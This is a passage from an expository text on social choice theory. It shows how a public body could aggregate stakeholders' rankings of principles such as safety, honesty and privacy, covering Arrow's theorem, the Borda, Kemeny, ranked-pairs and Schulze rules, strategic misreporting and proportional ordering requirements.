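Mori also considers a stronger Pareto condition. If nobody prefers B to A, the final ordering must rank A at least as high as B, and strictly higher if somebody prefers A. With expected-utility preferences and three or more options, no rule satisfies both this condition and representative consistency, even if it may favour particular people or options. With two options, the only rules that satisfy both fix one option in advance and choose it whenever at least one person prefers it. A body could use such a rule to protect its existing statement, but one supporter of the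 status quo could then block any change.

### Where the axiom comes from, and how to avoid the conflict

*Consistent representative democracy* (Chambers, 2007) introduced representative consistency for elections in which each person votes for one option from a finite list. The only rules that satisfy it along with anonymity and respect for unanimous votes are what Chambers calls partial priority rules, under which each voter can veto certain options. Mori's proof for rankings builds on this result by treating each complete ordering as an option.

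Bervoets and Merlin (2010), in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*, reach a similar conclusion for a looser system, in which groups may use different voting rules and the final stage ignores group size. If every group must respect its own unanimous votes, a system immune to regrouping either produces the same winner whatever the votes, or lets every voter single-handedly overturn at least one unanimous vote. They also report that in 2005 Perote-Peña found an impossibility result for full rankings with a fixed number of voters.

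Groups can avoid this problem if they do not have to settle on one answer before the final stage. *An axiomatic theory of political representation* (Chambers 2005) shows that proportional representation is immune to regrouping because each district passes on the proportions of its vote instead of a single winner. In the nine-person example, the groups would report one, one and three votes for honesty, and the total would be five however the nine people were grouped.

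The same method works for rankings if each group reports its pairwise counts. The body adds them up and applies Condorcet's advice, the Borda count or any other rule that uses only pairwise totals. The final ordering then doesn't depend on how the stakeholders are grouped, although the totals can still contain cycles. This does not contradict Mori's theorem, because the groups report counts instead of orderings.

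For a choice between two options, Chambers also constructs rules that are unaffected by regrouping and come as close as one likes to letting the majority in each district choose its representative. Each district passes on a lottery that almost always selects the majority's choice, though Chambers concedes that it may be hard to find a politician willing to represent a lottery. No comparable rules exist for three or more options.

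### When the groups are real communities

Pooling all the counts also removes the groups' influence as groups, which the body may have wanted to preserve. A patients' association that has debated its priorities and reached an agreement may want its view counted as a single position. Chambers notes that giving a district a single representative respects its "collective interest". A body that requires agreement in every group usually does so to stop a large group from outvoting a small one, and this protection works only if the result depends on who belongs to the small group.

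Representative consistency seems too strong a requirement for such communities because it demands the same result under every possible division, including one that nobody would propose, such as mixing half the patients with half the clinicians. Bervoets and Merlin conjecture that limiting the condition to groups of equal size would not make it much easier to meet, though for two candidates they extend their result only to groups of exactly two voters.

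The case for independence is much stronger when the groups exist only within the consultation. An organiser who knows the nine people's views can choose the winner by choosing the groups. Software that clusters people by their answers makes deliberate manipulation harder, but the clusters depend on which questions are asked. Adding ten statements about privacy could rearrange the groups and change which statements about safety qualify. The people in a cluster have usually never met or asked to be represented as a group, so there is less reason to let the result depend on how they are grouped.

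Even established groups can have uncertain membership. Bervoets and Merlin point out that American students can vote in either their home state or the state where they study. They prove that a system is immune to every regrouping exactly when no single person can change the result by switching groups, so a body that guards only against individual moves faces the same restrictions as one that guards against every regrouping.

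A body that wants to use groups can decide who belongs to each one before it collects any rankings, and for reasons unrelated to the likely result. It can then calculate the ordering without groups and with any other reasonably defensible grouping, such as profession instead of region. If honesty ranks above safety in some of these calculations and below it in others, the body should say so beside the published ordering. It needs to plan for this check at the start by recording both region and profession with each ranking, because counts by region alone cannot be regrouped by profession.

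## Choosing a rule that produces one ordering

Once the body has everyone's rankings, or each group's pairwise counts, it needs a procedure to turn them into one ordering. Several good procedures exist, and they can put different principles first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no procedure can meet five seemingly modest requirements at once.

### Arrow's theorem

The theorem applies whenever there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the five conditions, which mean the following for the public body.

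- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a transitive ordering, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks A above B, so does the summary ordering.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose every preference becomes the body's preference regardless of what the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B in the result depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

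Majority voting on each pair fails only the social ordering condition, and copying one person's ranking fails only non-dictatorship.

Independence is the condition most rules violate. Suppose the body has ordered five principles and somebody proposes a sixth. If everyone adds it to their ranking without changing the order of the other five, independence requires the published order of those five to stay the same.

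Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition keeps the list of options fixed and compares two profiles. A rule that never reorders the old principles when a new one is added also meets Arrow's condition, because the body could remove principles one at a time until only A and B were left, without changing their order. But a rule can meet Arrow's condition and still reorder the old principles. If a body copied Ana's ranking for lists of five and Ben's for lists of six, it would meet the condition on each list, but adding a sixth principle could change the order of the other five.

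The original cycle shows why independence is hard to satisfy. If the survey asks only about safety and privacy, 65 of the 100 people put privacy first, so the body does too. If the survey also includes honesty, the ordering "safety, honesty, privacy" reverses that decision, although nobody has changed their mind about safety and privacy. Every other ordering also reverses at least one majority.

It is debatable whether a good rule should satisfy independence. The condition stops drafters from influencing the result by choosing what else to put on the survey. But according to the encyclopedia, Gerry Mackie objects that "irrelevant" is a misleading word for options on the ballot. In the 2000 American presidential election, nobody needed to know what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln to compare Bush with Gore, but Ralph Nader was a candidate, and opinions about him were arguably relevant.

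### Why the five conditions conflict

A coalition is *decisive* for A over B if the ordering puts A above B whenever all its members do, whatever everyone else thinks. Weak Pareto makes all 100 people together decisive for every pair. The proof shrinks this coalition, keeping it decisive, until one person is left.

The proof first shows that a coalition that can decide the order of one pair can decide the order of every pair. Suppose a coalition gets A above B when everyone outside it ranks B above A. Let its members rank A, B, C, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The ordering puts A above B as before, and B above C because everyone does, so it must put A above C. The outsiders could have ranked A and C either way, so by independence the coalition is decisive for A over C. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

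The proof then splits the coalition. In the original example, suppose the 35 people who put safety first and the 33 who put honesty first are together decisive. Both blocks put honesty above privacy, so the ordering does too. If the ordering also puts safety above privacy, the 35 have prevailed over the other 65 on that pair. Otherwise, privacy is at least level with safety, and since honesty is above privacy, honesty is also above safety, which only the 33 wanted.

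Either way, a smaller coalition has prevailed on one pair against everyone else, so it is decisive for every pair. Repeating the argument on any decisive coalition of two or more people eventually leaves one person who is decisive for every pair, which makes that person a dictator.

### Four procedures

The four best-known rules for producing an ordering all keep Arrow's other conditions and give up independence.

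The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, awards points by position in each ranking. In the original example, safety scores 102, honesty 101 and privacy 97.

Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, chooses the ordering that agrees with the most of the people's pairwise judgements. "Safety, honesty, privacy" agrees with 170 of the 300 judgements, and the runner-up, "honesty, privacy, safety", with 166. A variant in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) squares each person's number of disagreements before adding them up.

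Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, turns Condorcet's advice into an exact procedure. It lists the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. For the 100 people, it drops the same majority as before, privacy over safety.

The Schulze method, proposed by Markus Schulze in 1997, compares chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its smallest majority. The method ranks A above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A. The strongest chain from safety to privacy runs through honesty and has a strength of 67, while the strongest chain from privacy to safety is the direct majority of 65, so safety ranks above privacy. By the same comparison, safety ranks above honesty, 67 to 65, and honesty ranks above privacy, 68 to 65.

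All four rules therefore produce "safety, honesty, privacy", and all four override the 65 people who put privacy above safety.

Kemeny's rule takes the most computation, and no known method is fast for every long list. This hardly matters for a value statement, because ten principles have about 3.6 million possible orderings, and a computer can check them all.

### When the Borda count overrides a majority

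The rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 people rank safety, honesty, privacy and 40 rank honesty, privacy, safety. A 60% majority puts safety above each of the other principles, and everyone puts honesty above privacy. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all return "safety, honesty, privacy". The Borda count gives honesty 140 points, safety 120 and privacy 40, so it ranks honesty first even though the majority prefers safety.

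Under the Borda count, each of the 60 gives safety one point more than honesty, but each of the 40 gives honesty two points more than safety, because they rank privacy in between. That wider gap depends on privacy being on the survey, so it may not show how much the 40 care, even though a supporter of the Borda count might read it that way. Without privacy, safety wins by 60 to 40.

Diss and Gori proved that the Borda count always respects a majority larger than (m−1)/m. It can override any smaller one. This happens when A's supporters rank A directly above B and everyone else ranks B first and A last, as in the example with 60 and 40 people. With 66 supporters, safety would still lose 134 to 132, but with 67 it would win 134 to 133.

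### When Kemeny's rule overrides a majority

Kemeny's rule has the same guarantee for a single pair. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes*, state that if a majority larger than (m−1)/m prefers one option to another, the rule always ranks the preferred option higher.

An example with four principles shows why. Suppose 76 of 100 people rank A above B, but the chosen ordering is B, C, D, A. We could fix this by moving A to the top or B to the bottom. Either move gains 76 − 24 = 52 agreements on A and B.

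Each repair may lose agreements involving C and D. But everyone who ranks A above B must also rank A above C, C above B, or both. At least 76 people therefore support one or both repairs with respect to C, so the two repairs together lose at most 48 agreements involving C. The same holds for D, which limits their combined loss to 96. The repair that loses less therefore loses at most 48 agreements and gains 52, so the original ordering cannot have had the most agreements.

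Adding a near-duplicate principle to the survey can make a smaller majority lose. Suppose the drafters add "confidentiality" to safety, honesty and privacy, and everyone ranks it directly below privacy.

| People | Ranking, most important first |
|---|---|
| 36 | safety, honesty, privacy, confidentiality |
| 34 | privacy, confidentiality, safety, honesty |
| 30 | honesty, privacy, confidentiality, safety |

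Safety beats honesty by 70 to 30, and honesty beats both privacy and confidentiality by 66 to 34. Privacy and confidentiality each beat safety by 64 to 36. The next table shows what each rule produces before and after the addition.

| Rule | Without confidentiality | With confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | safety, privacy, honesty | privacy, honesty, safety, confidentiality |
| Kemeny | safety, honesty, privacy | honesty, privacy, confidentiality, safety |
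| Ranked pairs | safety, honesty, privacy | safety, honesty, privacy, confidentiality |
| Schulze | safety, honesty, privacy | safety, honesty, privacy, confidentiality |

Under Kemeny's rule, adding the new word moves safety from first place to last. Putting safety first would override two majorities of 64, one for privacy and one for confidentiality. Putting it last overrides only the majority of 70 for safety over honesty, which creates less total disagreement. If the numbers are changed to 37, 37 and 26, the majority for safety over honesty rises to 74, and Kemeny's rule still overrides it. The 75% threshold in the guarantee for four principles therefore cannot be lowered.

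Social choice theorists call options that everyone ranks next to each other *clones*. Schulze (2018) proves in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that adding clones does not have this kind of effect on the Schulze method, and Tideman designed ranked pairs to avoid it too. This matters for value surveys, where several words often name nearly the same thing.

### The three-quarters result

Kemeny's rule does better when every comparison involving a principle has a clear winner. Phung and Hamel build on a 2014 theorem by Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier. If at least 75% of people agree on each comparison between safety and another principle, every Kemeny ordering places safety above the principles it beats and below those it loses to, however many there are. With ten principles, if safety loses to five and beats four by these margins, it comes sixth. A majority on a single pair would have to exceed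 90% to guarantee that pair's order.

A 75% threshold works because two majorities of that size share at least half the people. If 75% rank honesty above safety and 75% rank safety above privacy, at least 50% hold both views and so rank honesty above privacy. Placing honesty above safety and privacy below it therefore cannot put honesty and privacy in an order that most people reject.

Phung and Hamel show that slightly smaller majorities are enough when there are few options: 72.8% for six, 74% for twelve and 74.4% for twenty. The condition is still demanding. A principle loses the guarantee if even one of its comparisons is close, although other principles may still have it.

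### Keeping a promise about strong majorities

A body may have promised to respect every majority above a threshold whenever a single ordering can respect them all. In the example with confidentiality, the majorities above 65% do not form a cycle, so the body could keep this promise at a 65% threshold. It would break the promise by using Kemeny's rule, which overrides the 70 people who put safety above honesty. It would also break the promise by using the Borda count.

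If the majorities above the threshold contain no cycle, ranked pairs keeps all of them, because it rejects a majority only when that majority conflicts with others at least as large that it has already accepted. The Schulze method also guarantees that all of these majorities are kept, a property Schulze calls prudence.

### When two groups reach the same ordering

Kemeny's rule has a different advantage. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, prove that it is the only rule that meets three conditions, including treating all options alike and being consistent. Consistency means that if two separate groups reach the same ordering, they must also reach it when they merge. If the rule returns tied orderings and the groups share some of them, the merged group must get exactly the shared ones.

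The remaining condition is that if a majority ranks A above B, the rule may not place B immediately above A. If A and B tie and are neighbours in the ordering, the rule must allow them in either order. In the original cycle, "safety, honesty, privacy" meets this condition because the only majority it overrides ranks privacy above safety, and those two are not neighbours.

Kemeny's rule is consistent because an ordering that has the most agreements in each of two groups also has the most when we add the two counts. Borda points can be added across groups too, so the Borda count is also consistent, but it fails the condition on neighbours. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) uses the theorem to show that several other majority-based rules are inconsistent, including a generalisation of ranked pairs.

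Consistency is much weaker than Mori's representative consistency, which requires the same result under every grouping even when the groups disagree. Consistency applies only when the groups agree on the whole ordering. The following case shows that agreement on first place is not enough.

Suppose the original 100 people work in one office and 40 people work in another. In the second office, 21 people rank safety first, then privacy, then honesty, and the other 19 swap safety and privacy. Kemeny's rule puts safety first in each office. If the offices merge, 84 of the 140 people rank privacy above safety and 72 rank privacy above honesty, so the rule puts privacy first.

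No majority-based rule avoids this problem. Young and Levenglick prove that with three or more options, a rule for choosing winners cannot be consistent and also select the option that beats every other whenever one exists. Pooling the two offices' rankings under Kemeny's rule therefore preserves an ordering they share, but may not preserve a shared "top value".

### Misreporting

One argument for independence is that rules without it give people an incentive to misreport their rankings. The Borda count is easy to manipulate this way. In the example where it puts honesty first by 140 to 120, suppose 21 of the 60 people who favour safety falsely rank honesty last. Honesty drops to 119 points and safety wins. When critics pointed out this weakness, Borda is said to have replied that his method was meant for honest people.

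A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) defines a better ordering for a person as one that places fewer pairs in the opposite order from their true ranking.

A rule is *majority-consistent* if it returns the majority ordering whenever the majorities form one without ties or cycles. Lederer proves that no strategyproof rule is majority-consistent. The theorem applies to four or more options and nine or more people, except for groups of 10, 12, 14 or 16. For exactly four options, a computer proof extends it to every group of three or more people.

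The proof for nine people uses two cyclic profiles that differ in only one person's ranking. Changing one ranking in either profile can remove its cycle, and majority-consistency then determines the result. Strategyproofness limits how far the results for the cyclic profiles can differ from these results, leaving only one possible ordering for each. The person whose ranking differs can misreport it to reduce their disagreements with the result from three pairs to two.

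Giving up majority-consistency does not help much. Lederer also proves that no strategyproof rule can both treat all people alike and follow unanimous preferences when there are at least five options and an even number of people, or four options and a number of people divisible by four. So no such rule exists for a body that consults 100 people about four or more principles. Such rules exist for four options and three or five people.

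Lederer's example of misreporting under Kemeny's rule fits a council of five organisations.

| Organisation | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | safety, honesty, privacy, fairness |
| 2 | privacy, fairness, safety, honesty |
| 3 | fairness, honesty, safety, privacy |
| 4 | honesty, privacy, fairness, safety |
| 5 | safety, fairness, privacy, honesty |

If every organisation reports its true ranking, the result is "fairness, safety, honesty, privacy", which disagrees with organisation 4's ranking on four of the six pairs. If organisation 4 instead reports privacy above honesty, three orderings tie. A tie-break that favours privacy then selects "privacy, fairness, safety, honesty", which disagrees with organisation 4's true ranking on only three pairs.

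Bossert and Sprumont proved in 2014 that under Kemeny's rule a misreport can't change some pairs in an organisation's favour and leave the rest unchanged. In this example, organisation 4 gets privacy ranked above fairness and safety, but honesty is no longer ranked above privacy. Organisation 4 would probably not be pleased, since honesty, its favourite, falls from third place to last. The theorem treats all pairs as equally important, and an organisation that cares most about first place may have different reasons to misreport.

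Kemeny's rule is strategyproof for three principles if the body breaks ties suitably. When there are more than three, the body can make misreporting harder by collecting all the rankings before it reveals any of them. Misreporting is a greater concern in a small council than in a large survey, because council members often know each other's views and one ranking can easily change the result.

### Weakening Arrow's conditions

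Arrow's theorem does not distinguish between a rule that breaks a condition slightly and one that breaks it completely. Much later work therefore studies how far a condition must be weakened before acceptable rules exist.

Relaxing only the transitivity requirement achieves little. Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, an oligarchy replaces the dictator. Its members can together impose any preference they all share, and each can veto any strict preference that goes against their own.

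*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2022) obtains a more useful result by relaxing transitivity and independence together. It measures the advantage of A over B using only people's rankings of those two, as Arrow required, but the threshold this advantage must exceed can depend on the rest of their rankings.

One rule of this kind, Split Cycle, places A above B only if the majority ranking A above B is larger than the strength of the strongest chain of majorities leading from B back to A. In the original example, 65 people rank privacy above safety, but the chain from safety through honesty to privacy has a strength of 67, so privacy does not go above safety. Safety does go above honesty, by 67 to 65, and honesty goes above privacy, by 68 to 65.

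Under such a rule, adding honesty to the survey can change "privacy above safety" to "undecided", but never to "safety above privacy". The rule has no dictator, follows unanimous preferences and avoids cycles. However, it may not produce a full ordering. Here it leaves safety and privacy undecided, although it puts safety above honesty and honesty above privacy. If a rule always ranked every pair strictly, forbidding reversals would be the same as requiring independence, and Arrow's theorem would apply again.

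A body that needs a full ordering can settle for a weaker form of independence, in which removing the first or last option leaves the order of the others unchanged. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) restates Peyton Young's 1988 theorem that Kemeny's rule is the only consistent rule that meets this condition, treats all people and all options alike, and follows unanimous preferences.

In the original example, removing safety leaves honesty above privacy, and removing privacy leaves safety above honesty. But removing honesty, which is in the middle, moves privacy above safety. Under the Borda count, even removing the bottom principle can change the order of the others. In the example with 60 and 40 people, it ranks honesty first, safety second and privacy third, but removing privacy moves safety above honesty.

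The body could also collect grades instead of rankings, such as "essential", "important" and "optional". With an odd number of people, it can order the principles by their median grade, the middle one when a principle's grades are listed in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Adding a principle does not change the order of the others as long as nobody changes the grades they gave those principles. But if one person's "essential" is another's "important", the grades may carry no more information than rankings do, and a similar impossibility returns.

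### What speaks for each rule

The **Borda count** is the easiest to explain, because it sorts principles by their average position. It suits a body that wants to reward principles most people place fairly high, even if a majority prefers something else. The body should fix the list of principles before the survey and check it for near-duplicates.

**Kemeny's rule** suits a body whose regional offices may later merge their results, because an ordering that every office reached will still be a result after the merger. The result is also easy to explain, since no other ordering agrees with more of people's pairwise judgements. The rule also has a statistical justification if there is a correct ordering to discover.

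**Ranked pairs** is the best choice for a body that has promised to respect strong majorities. Outsiders can also follow how it reached the result, because the body can publish the majorities in order of size and show which ones it rejected and which larger ones they conflicted with. In the original example, the 65 people who put privacy above safety could see why their majority was rejected.

The **Schulze method** gives the same guarantee, though a chain of majorities is harder to explain than a list. It has the longest record of practical use among the majority-based rules. Schulze counts more than 200 organisations that use it, including the Debian software project, with over four million members in total. Most of them use it to elect people or decide referendums, so their experience is better evidence of whether the method is workable than of whether it orders values well.

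## Giving each group a share of the ordering

The Borda count, Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and the Schulze method can all produce an ordering that contradicts a large minority on every pair of principles. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank five principles in the order safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, openness, and the other 40 hold exactly the opposite ranking. Each of the ten pairs then has a 60% majority. All four rules return the larger group's ranking, so the 40 people don't get their way on any pair.

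The body could decide instead that 40% of the people should get their way on 40% of the pairs. Any pair that one group loses goes to the other, so the ordering would follow the larger group on six pairs and the smaller group on four. It would override four majorities of 60%, although no cycle makes this necessary.

A body cannot promise such shares and also promise to respect even very large majorities. If 90 people held the first ranking and 10 held the reverse, the 10 would be entitled to one pair, and the ordering would override the majority of 90 on that pair. With ten principles there are 45 pairs, so three people out of 100 would be entitled to one pair, against a majority of 97. The body has to choose between the two promises before it sees the rankings.

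The case for shares is clearest when one person sets the weights. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* gives the example of a traveller who wants hotels sorted 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location. Kemeny's rule would sort them by price alone. When the weights represent groups of people, it is less obvious that the majority should give up part of the ordering. Shares are easier to defend if the ordering will settle many conflicts over several years, because 40 people who lose every time have little reason to accept the statement.

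### Averaging rankings

Kemeny's rule minimises the total number of disagreements. If an ordering disagrees with each of the 60 people on *d* pairs, it disagrees with each of the 40 on 10 − *d*, so the total is 60*d* + 40(10 − *d*), which is smallest when *d* is 0. The squared Kemeny rule minimises 60*d*² + 40(10 − *d*)², which is 4,000 when *d* is 0, 2,400 when it is 4, and 2,500 when it is 3 or 5. The rule therefore chooses *d* = 4, an ordering that agrees with the 60 on six pairs and with the 40 on four. Squaring gives disproportionate weight to large disagreements with any one person, so the result behaves like a mean, while Kemeny's rule behaves like a median.

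When people hold only two different rankings, the rule divides the disputed pairs between the two groups in proportion to their sizes, up to rounding. The paper proves that no other rule does this while also treating all principles alike, staying consistent when groups merge, and letting a large enough group determine the result. The theorem resembles Young and Levenglick's theorem about Kemeny's rule, but replaces their condition about majorities with one about shares.

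In the example, however, 20 orderings tie. One is "openness, safety, honesty, privacy, fairness", which moves the larger group's last principle to the top. Another is "honesty, privacy, fairness, openness, safety", which moves the group's favourite to the bottom. Both agree with the group's 60 members on six pairs, but those members would hardly think them equally good.

The guarantee also weakens when people hold more than two different rankings. The rule never returns the exact reverse of a ranking that more than half the people hold, but with six principles it can completely reverse one that about 17% hold.

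### Three requirements for a proportional ordering

*Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) adapts a family of requirements from committee elections. It treats each ranking as a vote for a set of ordered pairs, such as "safety above honesty", and the published ordering as a committee of m(m−1)/2 such pairs that must together form one ranking.

- **Unanimous justified representation (uJR).** If the people who hold a given ranking are numerous enough to be due one pair, the ordering agrees with them on at least one.
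- **Unanimous proportional justified representation (uPJR).** If a share α of the people hold a given ranking, the ordering agrees with it on at least α·m(m−1)/2 pairs, rounded down.
- **Strong proportional justified representation (sPJR).** Take any set of people, whatever their rankings, who make up a share α of the total. At least α·m(m−1)/2 of the ordering's pairs, rounded down, must each have the support of somebody in that set.

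Lederer's example corresponds to 100 people ranking five principles. Of these, 50 rank them safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, openness; 40 rank them fairness, openness, safety, honesty, privacy; and 10 rank them openness, fairness, privacy, honesty, safety. The groups are due five, four and one of the ten pairs of principles, respectively, and the groups of 50 and 40 together are due nine.

| Ordering | Pairs shared with the 50 | With the 40 | With the 10 | Pairs backed by somebody in the 90 | Strongest requirement met |
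|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, openness | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | none |
| safety, honesty, privacy, openness, fairness | 9 | 3 | 1 | 9 | uJR |
| safety, privacy, openness, fairness, honesty | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | uPJR |
| safety, fairness, openness, honesty, privacy | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10 | sPJR |

The third ordering gives every group its share, but it puts privacy above honesty and openness above fairness, and 90 people disagree with both choices. An ordering can meet uPJR even if it ranks some pairs in a way that everyone opposes. Suppose six equal groups hold the six possible orderings of safety, honesty and privacy, and all of them put fairness fourth and openness fifth. Each group is due one pair. The ordering "fairness, openness, safety, honesty, privacy" gives each group at least that, since they all rank fairness above openness, but it puts everyone's last two principles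 first. sPJR rules this out because, when applied to all the people at once, it requires at least one person to agree with the ordering on every pair, which is the same as weak Pareto.

### Rules that meet the requirements

Kemeny's rule and the Borda count fail even uJR. So does squared Kemeny with five or more principles. In Lederer's counterexample, 10% of the people hold the ranking "safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, openness", and the rest divide equally among three other rankings. Squared Kemeny returns "openness, fairness, privacy, honesty, safety", the exact reverse of the 10%'s ranking. With longer lists, its output can agree with a ranking on no pairs of principles when it should agree on at least ten.

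Lederer's Proportional Sequential Borda rule meets uPJR by giving each group an imaginary budget equal to its share of the pairs. The groups of 60 and 40 people with opposed views start with 6 and 4. The rule fills the places from the top. In each round it counts Borda points among the remaining principles, weighting each group by its remaining budget, and places the principle with the most points. The price of that principle is the number of principles that will rank below it. The groups split the price in proportion to the points they contributed, but no group pays more than it has left.

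| Place | Budget of the 60 | Budget of the 40 | Principle placed | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | safety | the 60 pay 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | openness | the 40 pay 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | honesty | the 60 pay 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | fairness | the 40 pay 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | privacy | none |

The result agrees with the larger group on six pairs and with the smaller group on four. The method works because people who share a ranking never pay more for a principle than the number of pairs they gain from it, and less than one unit of budget is left at the end. A group due four pairs must therefore spend more than three units, so it gains at least four.

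A drawback in the example is that privacy finishes last, even though both groups rank it third and so disagree about it less than about any other principle. A body that hopes to find common ground may not want a procedure that gives each side its favourites in turn.

The rule can fail sPJR because people with similar rankings may together pay more for a principle than the number of pairs they gain as a group. Lederer's Flow-adjusting Borda rule prevents this by pricing each pair separately at one unit and letting only people who agree with a pair pay for it. The simpler rule's failure may not matter much for a short statement. In Lederer's counterexample, which has 26 options, a group due 293 of the 325 pairs gets 292.

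A more serious problem is that uPJR protects only people whose rankings are identical. If 100 people submit 100 different rankings of five principles, each is due a tenth of a pair, which rounds down to zero. Even if 40 of them agree on almost everything, uPJR guarantees them nothing. sPJR gives them four pairs, but only one of the 40 has to agree with each pair. Both of Lederer's rules also guarantee any group an average level of agreement, but for 40 people and five principles it is less than one pair each. Lederer leaves for future work stronger guarantees for people with similar rankings.

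Proportional rules are also open to misreporting. Lederer's impossibility theorem for strategyproof rules applies to Lederer's two rules and squared Kemeny because they treat all people alike and follow unanimous preferences. Squared Kemeny also lacks the limited protection that Kemeny's rule offers, since a person can misreport to change one pair in their favour without changing the rest of the ordering.

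### Shares of the top places

Counting pairs gives last place as much weight as first, which Lederer calls perhaps the biggest restriction of the approach. The alternative is to count places from the top. If 60% of the people rank the same principles above all others, they are due one of the first two places and two of the first four. *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (2024) shows that a single ordering can meet this requirement however many places are counted.

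For the two opposed groups, the requirement rules out the ordering "honesty, privacy, fairness, openness, safety", because safety, which 60 people rank first, must be in the top two. The ordering from Lederer's budget method, "safety, openness, honesty, fairness, privacy", meets the requirement at every length.

In its original form, this protection disappears if one member of the group ranks a single outside principle above one of the group's shared favourites. Micha and Kizilkaya propose a version in which the group loses at most one place for each outside principle that breaks the agreement, and they prove that no uniformly smaller penalty would always work. This helps large groups more than small ones, since a group that is due only one of the first few places can still lose it because of one unusual ranking.

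### Shares over many decisions

A body may also want to use its principles to rank cases, such as pending requests for records. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study linear ranking rules, which score each case by a weighted sum of its features and apply the same weights to every new batch. Each group has its own preferred weights. A group that makes up a share α of the people should agree with the resulting rankings on at least a share α of the pairs of cases, on average over time.

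Averaging the groups' weights does not give each group a share of the ordering. If 60 people give openness a weight of +1 and 40 give it −1, the average is +0.2, which ranks cases exactly as +1 does, so the 40 people never get their way.

Baharav and colleagues prove that the *angular mean* does achieve it. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no ranking, so only their direction matters. The angular mean is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to the groups' directions, with each group weighted by its size. For the 60 and the 40, whose directions are 180° apart, it lies 72° from the first and 108° from the second. If cases are spread evenly in all directions, two sets of weights at an angle θ agree on a share 1 − θ/180° of pairs, so the angular mean agrees with the 60 on 60% of pairs and with the 40 on 40%. In general, the angular mean is never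 more than (1 − α)·180° from a group with share α.

However, the method can produce strange weights. Suppose the cases differ in openness and cost, and both groups give cost a weight of zero. A direction 72° from the larger group's has a weight of about 0.31 on openness and either 0.95 or −0.95 on cost. Staff would then rank requests mainly by cost, which neither group cares about. Each group gets its share largely because a ranking by cost agrees with it about half the time.

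Fixed weights also cannot guarantee each group its share in every batch. If the requests in a batch differ only in openness, the weights reproduce one group's ranking and reverse the other's. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed linear rule avoids this problem, although the shortfall shrinks as batches grow. Lederer's budget method can avoid it, apart from rounding, because it calculates a new ordering for each batch.

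In tests on data about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donation, five rules performed about equally well because participants' weights were similar. The rules differed when the researchers kept only the two features that divided participants most. In the kidney data, averaging the weights then gave the worst-off participant 0.3 times their proportional share, the angular mean gave 3.3 times, and Lederer's budget method gave 76 times. But each of the 404 participants counted as a separate group, so a proportional share meant agreement on only about 0.25% of pairs, and an individual could receive it and still lose nearly every decision. A result of 3.3 times that share means agreement on less than 1% of pairs, and 76 times means about 19%.

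### Publishing several orderings

A body that publishes several orderings can represent opposed views separately instead of blending them into one. With five orderings, it can use three for the ranking held by the 60 people and two for the ranking held by the 40, reproducing both exactly.

Halpern and colleagues define two other tests besides pairwise proportionality. In all three, if at least t·n/k of the *n* people's rankings share a feature, at least *t* of the *k* published orderings must have it too. The tests differ only in which feature they use.

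- **Positional proportionality:** a given principle is among the top *l* places.
- **Pairwise proportionality:** one given principle is above another.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions:** a given set of principles fills the top places, in any order.

Their example has four people, three options and two published orderings. Two people rank safety over honesty over privacy, one ranks honesty over privacy over safety, and one ranks privacy over safety over honesty. Any feature that two or three people share must then appear in at least one of the two orderings.

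| Published orderings | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety, privacy, honesty; privacy, honesty, safety | passes | fails: honesty is never above privacy | fails: safety and honesty never fill the top two places |
| honesty, safety, privacy; privacy, safety, honesty | fails: safety is never first | passes | fails: safety is never first |
| safety, honesty, privacy; honesty, safety, privacy | fails: privacy is never in the top two | fails: privacy is never above safety | passes |

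Passing one test therefore does not imply passing another. Here the body can pass all three by publishing two orderings, "safety, honesty, privacy" and "honesty, privacy, safety".

**Why two of the tests can always be met.** For positional proportionality, the orderings can be written as a grid with a column for each ordering and a row for each place. The people's top *l* places contain l·n entries in total. The test scales these down by k/n and rounds down, so it never requires more than the l·k entries that fit in the top *l* rows. The body can therefore fill the grid from the top. A principle may then appear twice in one column, but a theorem about matchings guarantees that swapping entries within rows can fix this, and these swaps keep every entry at the same place.

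For solid coalitions, each ranking is a path through growing sets. "Safety, honesty, privacy" goes from {safety} to {safety, honesty} to all three. If each of the *n* people sends *k*/*n* units of flow along their path, the total is *k*, and each set receives at least as many units as the number of orderings that must pass through it. By a standard theorem on network flows, whenever fractional flows can meet whole-number minimums like these, whole-number flows can too. The whole-number solution gives *k* paths, which are the *k* orderings.

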